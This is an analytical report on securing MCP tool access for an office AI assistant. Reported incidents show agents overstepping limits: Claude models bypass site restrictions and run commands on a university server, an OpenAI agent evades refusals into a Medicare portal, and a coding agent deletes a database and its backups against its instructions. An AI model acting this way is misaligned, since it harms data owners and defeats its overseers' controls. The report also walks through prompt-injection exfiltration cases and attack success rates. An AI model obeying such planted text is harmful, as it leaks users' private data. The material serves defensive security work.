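An outward channel can be private. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration by the research company General Analysis that used the MCP server of the database company Supabase. A developer asks the programming assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, which customers wrote. One ticket contains instructions for the model. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and adds the contents as a new message in the same ticket. The attacker, who opened the ticket as a customer, can then read the message.

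In the GitHub case, the data left through a public page, but here it moved from one database table to another. The attack involved no email or request to an unfamiliar address, and a network log would have contained only normal database traffic. An assessor who asked whether the server could contact the internet might have answered no and marked the outward condition as absent. The assessor would have found the way out by asking the inventory's question about who reads what the assistant writes.

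The attack needed an account that could read the token table and write to the support messages. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode limited to one project, and Willison notes that read-only access prevents data from being leaked through those messages.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through the protocol. It also objected to the claim that the server bypassed row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. According to the company, the database still enforces those rules, but an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The disagreement matters little for an inventory of access, because the account was not subject to the rules.

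Supabase agrees that read-only access does not fully solve the problem, because hostile text in the database can still lead the model to output private data. That data can leak if the same host has another tool that can send it out. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to ignore any commands in the results, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

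In the server's tool list, Supabase describes `execute_sql` as running raw SQL, the language of database commands. If its database account has enough permissions, this tool alone can read a customer's message, read a private table and write the result where the customer will see it.

Data could leak in a similar way through Google Calendar. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the company Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Google's assistant Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. With many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could see the new event. This attack no longer works, but an office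 system could easily have the same weakness. If the benefit office let its assistant add notes that claimants can see in their online accounts, those notes could reveal private data to an attacker, even though the text never left the council's own database.

### A dishonest server beside an honest one

The GitHub and Supabase attacks used servers that worked as their makers intended. An attacker can also supply the server. *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) examines how little skill this takes.

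They started from a weather server, a beginner's example in the protocol's documentation, and added fewer than 25 lines of code. The new code created a tool that sends data to a free website, which displays whatever it receives, and a prompt template that presented checking the user's bank balance as part of personalised weather advice. They connected this server to Claude Desktop, along with a separate server for the bank Monzo that had access to one author's real account.

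When the author asked for a forecast through the template, the model fetched the balance from the banking server. It then passed the balance, the author's location and the time to the weather server's new tool, which sent them to the website. The setup took under two hours and cost nothing.

The weather server supplied the untrusted instructions and a channel for sending data out, and the banking server supplied the private data. The weather server had no bank credential and no connection to the banking server. A reviewer who looked only at the weather server would have found a program that contacts the internet, as any weather service must. On a host with no private data, it would have had little to steal.

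The paper shows that the attack takes little effort, but it reports only one demonstration and no success rate. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that disclosed the account balance to the attacker. Croce and South assume that a typical user would accept these requests as normal personalisation, but did not test this on other people. The victim must also have a banking server installed and a valid login, and a Monzo login expires after 30 hours.

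Hostile servers exist outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions placed in a tool's own description) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The article gives no share for all servers, so an office cannot use the figure to estimate how likely it is to install a bad one. The finding does suggest that an office should treat tool descriptions from unknown suppliers as untrusted text in its inventory, since, as an Ox researcher put it, "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

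### How many published tools could serve in such an attack

In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (first titled *Mind Your Server*), Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how common the necessary tools are. They searched 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, collected from three public lists, for tools that could fill one of three roles, which match Willison's conditions. An ingestion tool fetches text that an outsider may control. A privacy tool reads sensitive files or messages. A network tool sends text to an outside destination.

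A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three people checked its answers. This left 5,666 tools that might be usable. The team then ran those tools in Cursor and confirmed a usable role for 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of the servers. Of these tools, 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. These counts add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools filled two roles or all three.

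Probably more than 1,062 of the 5,666 tools are usable in an attack, because about 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain, and others needed elaborate setups or did not run reliably. But filling one of the roles is not a flaw. A tool that sends email is working as intended, and it becomes part of an attack only alongside tools that fill the other roles.

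The team next built ten chains from popular servers and planted instructions where the ingestion tool would find them. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor with its default choice of model and with automatic execution, so no person had to approve a call. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The success rates differed a great deal:

| Untrusted text enters through | Private data comes from | Data leaves through | Successes in 10 runs |
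|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | A local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| A web page | Settings of a desktop control program | Notion page | 7 |
| A Microsoft 365 email | Earlier emails in the same account | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
| A web page | A database query | Issue in the project tool Linear | 1 |
| A web page | A work-planning board | Folder name in a music collection | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how naturally the tools fit together. Reading a file and emailing it is a plausible task, but copying a work plan into the name of a record collection is not, and it was hard to get the model to do it. Each chain was run only ten times, so a gap such as 3 against 1 could be chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 is too large for that.

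The team used the chain that leaked data most often to compare models. They tried it with three styles of instruction in five host applications, five times per combination. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek R1, which ran in only four of the applications, leaked data in 45 of 60. For some models, the host application also mattered. Nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks occurred in OpenAI's Codex.

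Automatic execution makes these results worse than they would be for a careful user who reads every request, but the setting is not unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve all actions automatically.

### How often current models resist

The best models of late 2026 resist most injected instructions. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results. Attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve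 Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Protective software around the model can lower the rate further. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. The attack success rate was 3.7% without the product's safeguards and zero with them. One safeguard scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and another blocks dangerous actions before they run.

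An attack success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If each attempt without safeguards had had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, so some scenarios evidently failed early while others withstood every attempt. An office cannot tell from the average which of these scenarios its own setup resembles.

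Willison dismissed products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. The best models now do better than that, even when an attacker gets 15 attempts. His objection still applies because an attacker can easily keep trying and needs only one success. Attackers also change their methods. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

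The benefit office can reasonably rate a leak as less likely if its model resists attacks, but a leak could still be just as large because the case account gives access to 4,000 files. The office could also lose this protection by changing only the model. Replacing Gemini 4 Argon with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would raise the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test about fortyfold, while the inventory of tools, accounts and namespaces would stay the same.

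### Counting the paths in the benefit office

A simple count can show how much a new tool adds to the opportunities for theft. Each route that an attacker might use combines one place where hostile text enters, one source of private data and one way out, so the number of routes is a product:

paths = private sources × untrusted sources × outward channels

At the start, the benefit office's assistant has two private sources, `search_cases` and `read_case`. `read_case` is also its only untrusted source, because case files include documents that applicants uploaded. `search_policy` is neither private nor untrusted, because it returns only what staff have written. The assistant has no outward channel of its own, because `draft_letter` only saves a draft, which a caseworker reads before sending.

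Suppose the office then adds `send_letter`, which posts a letter without that review, and later connects a shared inbox with two tools, `read_inbox` and `send_email`.

| Stage | Private sources | Untrusted sources | Outward channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | `search_cases`, `read_case` | `read_case` | None | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| With `send_letter` | `search_cases`, `read_case` | `read_case` | `send_letter` | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
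| With the shared inbox as well | `search_cases`, `read_case`, `read_inbox` | `read_case`, `read_inbox` | `send_letter`, `send_email` | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |

One of the two paths at the middle stage would start with an applicant uploading a bank statement that contains instructions for the model. A caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the claim, and `read_case` returns the statement with the rest of the case file. The model follows the instructions, uses `read_case` again to open another household's file, and posts the details with `send_letter`. Restricting letters to claimants' registered addresses would not help, because the attacker is a claimant.

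The inbox makes a larger difference because it adds to all three factors. Anyone with an email address can now put text in front of the model, whereas an attacker previously had to file a claim. Assessing the inbox's two tools separately can hide part of the increase. Adding only `read_inbox` to `send_letter` would give 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths, four more than before. Adding only `send_email` would give 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, two more than before. Two reviewers who each assessed one of the tools would therefore expect eight paths, but the assistant would have 12.

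The path count is useful for ranking changes and for noticing when it rises from zero, but it does not measure probability. Paths differ in how readily a model follows them (Zhao's chains ranged from 0 to 8 successes), so twelve paths are not six times as dangerous as two. The count also leaves out how resistant the model is and whether anyone approves the calls.

The number of paths also doesn't measure how much an attacker could take. If an administrator gave the case account access to a second district's files, many more households would be exposed, but there would still be two paths.

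One tool may fill two roles, as `read_case` does, or all three, as `execute_sql` can. A host with only `execute_sql` would have just one path (1 × 1 × 1) but could still lose an entire database. The inventory should therefore record every role a tool can fill, rather than assign it to a single category.

Assessors may reasonably disagree about what belongs in each column. For example, `search_cases` returns names that applicants typed themselves, so a strict assessor would count it as a second untrusted source and find four paths with `send_letter`. The starting count of zero assumes that the host does not load remote images that the model places in its answers, and that caseworkers actually read drafts before sending them.

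Even a well-founded count of zero applies only to data theft. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks in which a message in a chat channel leads the model to run a command or overwrite a file. These attacks involve no private data or outward channel. At the benefit office, instructions in an uploaded document could make the assistant leave a large bank balance out of its summary, and the caseworker might then approve a claim that the office should have refused.

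## What the AI system can do wrong without an attacker

An AI system can harm people even when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a task, work around a restriction, or pick a more powerful tool than the job needs. How often this happens depends largely on the model, but the system's access limits how much damage it can do.

Suppose a caseworker asks the benefit office's assistant to chase missing tenancy agreements, meaning only the five cases on their own list, but the assistant takes this to mean every case in the district. If it only has `draft_letter`, someone has to delete a folder of unwanted drafts, but if it has `send_letter`, hundreds of households may get a letter demanding a document they have already sent.

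### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases from testing and from the company's own use of Claude, in which the models had live internet access. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and ran commands there to complete its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 twice used access tokens to reach public data that a government body charges for.

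Other cases look more like misunderstandings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

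Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The police department marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its crime centre. But Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it on 18 July. The department called the delay unacceptable.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic then withdrew live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In a test, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case. This is limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next workaround may be different.

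More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found that Claude may have reached the internet during some of them, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents it found were from April. In August, it found another incident, from January, in transcripts the review had missed. Anthropic had full records of what its models did, but still took at least six months to find that incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

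### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the system behind a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent got around these refusals. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

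The portal holds national totals. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, but the agent did see unpublished statistics and internal file names. The government said three other health-related sites might also have been affected.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while looking for misaligned activity by its models. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 30 days later by writing to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI gave the affected organisations technical information to help them fix weaknesses, but the September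 reports don't mention it withdrawing any access from its agents.

The reports on both companies describe ordinary web access rather than MCP servers, but a web-browsing tool on an MCP server would give a model much the same reach. The Medicare case also shows that an inventory based on credentials can miss some of what an agent can reach. A list of the agent's accounts and scopes would not have included the portal's internal files, because nobody had given the agent permission to open them. The agent could reach them through its internet connection because the portal had a weakness.

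### A deleted production database

In 2026, a programming agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups with a single request. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent ran in Cursor on a Claude model. Its standing instructions prohibited destructive operations, but it sent the request without asking anyone for confirmation.

The agent must have held or found a credential that could delete both the database and the backups. If deleting the backups had required a separate credential that the agent couldn't reach, the company could have restored its data. Li and colleagues cite the case as an example of overbroad authorization and do not attribute it to an MCP server. They don't report how many customers lost data, how soon the company noticed, or what access it then withdrew.

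Google's programming tool Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive in 2025 while its automatic approval mode was on, and Amazon's Kiro agent deleted a production environment in 2026.

### How often models choose a stronger tool than they need

Incidents show that these failures happen but give no rate. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured one kind of failure in a simulation. They call a choice over-privileged if a weaker tool could have done the task and the agent had not yet ruled it out. If p(t) is the privilege level of a tool t, and U is the set of suitable tools that the agent has not ruled out, then choosing tool h is over-privileged when

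there is a tool ℓ in U with p(ℓ) < p(h)

Each of the 544 scenarios offers six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. One scenario asks the agent to change a single employee's manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while the powerful ones skip those checks, for example by writing straight to the employee database. Two AI judges and then human reviewers confirmed that all six tools can do the job in every scenario. The agent has five turns, and the ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

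Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2 used powerful tools much more often after encountering errors. It began with one in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. An assistant that behaves well while the office's systems are working may therefore switch to more powerful tools during an outage.

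Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with almost no loss on general tests.

### Giving authority a price

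Excess access was common before AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They argue that an agent cannot limit the permissions it uses if it never sees which ones each option would require.

Under their proposal, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan draws on a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees the price and can return a permission early to save money. A separate program, which the agent cannot overrule, issues the credentials and takes them back. The cost per minute is

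cost = s × (sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions)

Here w is the power of the permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent repeats requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel together. It is 1.5 with one of those three present and 3 with two, and the issuer always refuses to add the third.

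In the worked example, an agent has to repair a public software project and has already read untrusted comments, so s is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds an outward channel, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six more and returns it, uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

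The budget also limits a badly behaved agent. If it starts with 600 units and gains 5 a minute, it can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 in an hour unless the owner grants more. That is enough for write access to at most five projects for the whole hour.

These figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment. The limit holds only if every credential passes through the issuer, so it would not cover a key left in a settings file. It restricts how long an agent holds authority, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. The paper therefore recommends that owners forbid irreversible actions or approve each one separately.

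### Whether models respond to the price

A follow-up experiment tested the idea's main assumption. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran Yang's 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", but enforced no restrictions. In some runs they also told the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The first call to each ordinary tool always failed, and the second always worked.

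The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of scenarios. Each cell shows the result with no added information, then with labels, then with labels and the instruction.

| Model | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7 → 85.5 → 67.5 | 11.8 → 14.0 → 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 → 71.3 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 5.7 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 → 76.5 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 14.2 → 30.7 |
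| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 → 73.0 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 21.5 → 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 → 9.7 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 52.4 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 → 5.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 14.7 → 20.0 |

The labels alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate on Yang's measure from 38.4% to 19.1%. But that measure counts the use of a powerful tool only if the agent hasn't yet tried every ordinary one, and the labels mostly led the agent to try the ordinary tools first. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and then used the same powerful one. It successfully retried the first tool only when it was given the instruction as well.

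Labels giving each tool's response time never lowered the rate significantly, so the models were responding to the content of the labels and not just to extra text. On the two Qwen3 models, most of the effect remained when the team made 30% of the costs random. The method therefore tolerates small errors, but a model may also follow a label that is wrong. MCP's tool annotations could mislead a model in the same way, so an office that wants such labels should write its own.

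### The case for wider access

Narrow access limits what an assistant can do without further approval. An assistant that may only read one code repository can summarise its bug reports, but the next task may be a repair, which needs write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Either the work fails or someone has to approve more access each time. Approval can become a formality. Users of Anthropic's programming agent accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to figures cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

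A cautious model can also leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool in the follow-up experiment, but with no added information it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The instruction alone raised completion to 32%, nearly all of it without a powerful tool, so part of the problem was that the model gave up too soon, and fixing that would not have required more access.

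A second argument for wider access, supported by good evidence, is that better models misuse it less. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card (the safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% in one test, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where testers wrote the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview still took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, about half the rate of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

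Mythos Preview is also the model that ran commands on the university's server. At a rate just under 0.01%, an assistant that produces 2,000 responses a day would average almost one case per five-day working week. A rate that would be excellent for typing errors in a draft would not be good enough for an assistant that can delete a database and its backups.

System cards are also better for comparing models than for predicting how one will behave in a particular office. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover agents that bypass explicit refusals, destroy data or exceed their permissions. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's study, though, models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The study also found that models with better test scores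 tended to do better in real use. An office can reasonably use such scores to choose a model and to allow it more freedom where mistakes are easy to correct, but not to justify access that could do permanent damage.

### Three questions for each permission

For every permission in its inventory, the office should ask whether it can undo the effect, how many people one call can affect, and who would notice a mistake. For comparison, the last two rows below show permissions the assistant does not have.

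| Permission | Can the office undo it? | People affected by one call | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case file | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can take back details once they have been passed on | One household | The caseworker, if the answer is clearly about someone else |
| Save a draft letter | Yes, by deleting it | One household | The caseworker who reviews it |
| Send a letter | No, the office can only send a correction | One household | The claimant, some days later |
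| Suspend a payment | Partly: it can pay the arrears, but the tenant may already have missed the rent | One household | The tenant or landlord, when rent is due |
| Delete records from the case database | Only from a backup that the same account cannot delete | Everyone in up to 4,000 case files | The next caseworker who opens a missing file |

Of the three, reversibility may need the most attention. Yang and colleagues sorted their scenarios by type of risk, and all eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool more often when the risk was a lasting change than when it was an effect on too many people. GPT-5.2 did so in 16.5% of scenarios with the first risk and 2% of scenarios with the second.

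The number of people affected by one call can be misleading because an assistant can repeat a mistake. A rough upper estimate is

people affected = people per call × calls per hour × hours until someone stops it

up to the number of people whose data or payments the account can reach. If the assistant wrongly sends 60 letters an hour, each to a different household, and the first complaint arrives after two eight-hour working days, it will have written to 1 × 60 × 16 = 960 households. If a caseworker checks the sent letters at the end of each day, the figure is 480.

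The answer to "who would notice?" should therefore name a person and a time. "The supplier monitors the system" is a poor answer, given that in one summer OpenAI took 54 days to find an intrusion and Anthropic took 72 days to find a false police tip.

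## Limiting permissions and reach

Once the benefit office knows which permissions could do lasting harm, it can limit them. The most reliable limits don't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of the call. A database that blocks access to a file will do so whether the request came from an attacker's instruction, a misreading or a software bug. Approval by a caseworker is less reliable because it depends on how carefully a busy person reads the request.

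| Control | What it limits | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Which namespaces a tool's login can reach | The system that holds the data |
| Read-only access | Whether a tool can change anything | The system that holds the data, or the MCP server's code |
| Tool allowlist | Which operations the model can request | The host or the MCP server |
| Sandbox | Which files, programs and addresses a server can use | The machine that runs the server |
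| Information-flow rules | Which calls may follow which | A checkpoint between host and servers |
| Human approval | Whether one particular call runs | The host |
| Tool annotations | Nothing by themselves | Nowhere, unless the host acts on them |

The table lists the controls roughly from strongest to weakest, but they stop different things. A sandbox, listed fourth, is still the main protection against a server on an office laptop reading the laptop's other files. Each control belongs in the inventory, because removing one later can expand what the assistant can do as much as adding a tool.

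### Separate credentials

The office can give each tool its own account, with access only to the namespace that the tool needs. The system that holds the data checks the account on every request, so the limit holds even if the model, the host and the MCP server all go wrong.

If `search_cases` had its own account that could read only a table of names and case numbers, a flaw in it could not expose uploaded documents. The office could also limit `read_case` to the files of the caseworker who is logged in. An AI system following an instruction hidden in a bank statement could then read that caseworker's files but not the rest of the 4,000.

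Separate accounts with narrow permissions take more work to administer. Each account needs an owner, an expiry date and somebody to replace its password, and a caseworker who covers for a colleague has to be granted extra access. After a few delays in getting access, people are tempted to create one broad account for everything.

Separating accounts also fails if their credentials are stored together. A tool that can read a settings file containing five passwords has all five. And separate accounts don't keep data apart once it is in the model's input, because the model can read data with one account and write it with another.

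### Scopes and step-up authorization

For remote servers that use OAuth, the office can narrow a credential further with scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains a token and, later, a broader one. Suppose the letter server used OAuth and had three scopes: `letters:draft` for saving drafts, `letters:read` for looking up letters already sent, and `letters:send` for sending them.

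1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and names the scope it requires, here `letters:draft`.
2. The client opens the caseworker's browser at the authorization server, the program that checks logins and issues tokens. The caseworker sees the requested scope and approves it.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that scope, valid only at this MCP server. The client attaches it to every request.
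4. Later, the model calls a tool that needs more. The server refuses with status code 403 and names the missing scope.
5. The client requests a new token, the caseworker approves the addition, and the client repeats the call.

Steps 4 and 5 are *step-up authorization*. The refusal in step 4 might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="letters:send"
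```

The caseworker decides whether the system may send letters when a letter is ready to go, so anyone who steals the token before then cannot use it to send anything.

Other parts of the official guidance lead to tokens with broader permissions. If the server names no scope in step 1, the client requests every scope that the server publishes. According to the specification, the published list is meant to include only the scopes needed for basic use. But Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes publishing every scope as a common mistake, so the safety of this fallback depends on what each developer publishes. The maintainers' reason for the fallback is that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes a task will need, and that the user and the authorization server can cut the list down. The security guidance also warns that users turn away from consent screens with too many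 scopes.

The advice on step 4 is also mixed. It recommends that the server request the missing scope together with related ones that people often need at the same time, which reduces the number of prompts, but it lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a mistake. Each developer has to decide which privileges are related, for example whether reading old letters is related to sending new ones.

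### A token that only grows

In step 5, the client does not request the new scope alone. It combines the scopes it has requested before with those the server has just named, and requests the whole set. Over three requests, the caseworker's token grows like this:

| Request | Scope the server names | Scopes the client requests | What the token then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | `letters:draft` | `letters:draft` | Saving drafts |
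| Look up an old letter | `letters:read` | `letters:draft`, `letters:read` | Saving drafts, reading sent letters |
| Send one letter | `letters:send` | `letters:draft`, `letters:read`, `letters:send` | Saving drafts, reading sent letters, sending |

If the caseworker next asks for another draft, the client's existing token is sufficient, so the client doesn't request a new one, and the token still permits sending. No step in the procedure produces a token with fewer scopes. The client may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the caseworker, so the permission to send could last long after the one letter that needed it. Because the client adds new scopes to those it has already requested, rather than only those it was granted, a scope the caseworker declined may reappear on the next consent screen.

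The rule exists because replacing a client's old scope with a new one caused failures. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test with the official TypeScript development kit and a server that kept employee records. The client first obtained `employees:read`. When it called a tool that needed `employees:write`, it replaced the first scope with the second and could no longer read. The next read triggered another login, which removed the permission to write, and the cycle repeated endlessly, reopening the browser each time.

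The guidance at the time expected servers to repeat a client's earlier scopes whenever they refused a request. Soormally objected that a server should state what an operation needs and leave the client to keep track of the scopes it already has. The July 2026 version adopted this approach. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects the change to agents that work for long periods and need more privileges along the way. Such agents' tokens also have the most time to accumulate scopes.

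An office can limit this growth at its authorization server, which may grant fewer scopes than a client requests. The office could make tokens with `letters:send` expire after a few minutes, or require a separate login for sending so that the drafting token never includes that scope.

Many servers offer no scopes to limit. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45% used OAuth. A fixed key may have its own limits, but it doesn't support step-up authorization, in which a client requests more scopes as it needs them. Servers that the host starts on the same machine don't use this procedure either, since under the specification they take their credentials from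 the environment.

Host software can also be an obstacle. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported on Cursor's support forum, in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, that Cursor showed no prompt when a server required another scope, and that the user had to log out and give consent again from the start. The person who replied had trouble finding a server to test this with, because all the servers they used granted the full permissions of the user's account.

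### Tokens and consent in the wrong hands

A scope limits a token only if each server checks that the token is meant for it. In *token passthrough*, a server skips this check and forwards the client's token unchanged. Someone who steals a token for one service may then be able to use it at another. The client can also bypass limits that the MCP server was supposed to apply, such as a cap on requests per minute. Because the protocol forbids passthrough, a server that calls another system needs a separate token for that system.

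The confused deputy problem can also occur in OAuth, through a browser cookie. Some MCP servers connect many clients to one outside service and identify themselves to that service with a single fixed ID. When a caseworker first approves access, the service may store a cookie in the browser that records consent for that ID.

An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, gives a return address they control, and sends the caseworker a link. When the caseworker clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server sends the resulting login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each client separately before it contacts the outside service.

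Zhou and colleagues tested the login procedures of 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. These servers do not represent all 2,428 that used OAuth, because the team could test only those that let clients register automatically. Of the 119, 81 acted as a go-between for an outside service, which the cookie attack requires.

### Read-only access

Read-only access prevents a tool from changing, deleting or sending anything through the account. It is strongest when the system holding the data enforces it, as the case database does for the benefit office. Many MCP servers also have their own read-only setting, which is easier to turn on but relies on the server's code, so a bug there could still let a tool use whatever rights the account has.

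An assistant with read-only access cannot do any work that involves a change, which may be why few people choose this setting. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server.

Read-only access does not keep data secret, as Supabase conceded about its own server. Some operations that look like reading also send data. For example, fetching a web page whose address contains a claimant's details sends those details to the site.

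### Tool allowlists

An allowlist names the tools the model may use, and the host or server withholds all others. It takes minutes to set up and stops the model from picking a needlessly powerful tool that isn't on the list. A list of forbidden tools is weaker because any tool the supplier adds later is permitted until somebody notices it.

An allowlist doesn't narrow the credential's permissions, and it does little if an allowed tool is itself broad, as `execute_sql` and GitHub's `issue_write` are. For such tools, the list has to restrict arguments as well as tool names.

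A restriction that looks narrow may not limit what a tool can reach. Li and colleagues describe hosts in which a user can choose to always allow a search tool within one project folder. This permission applies only when the user is working in that folder, but the tool can still search the whole home directory.

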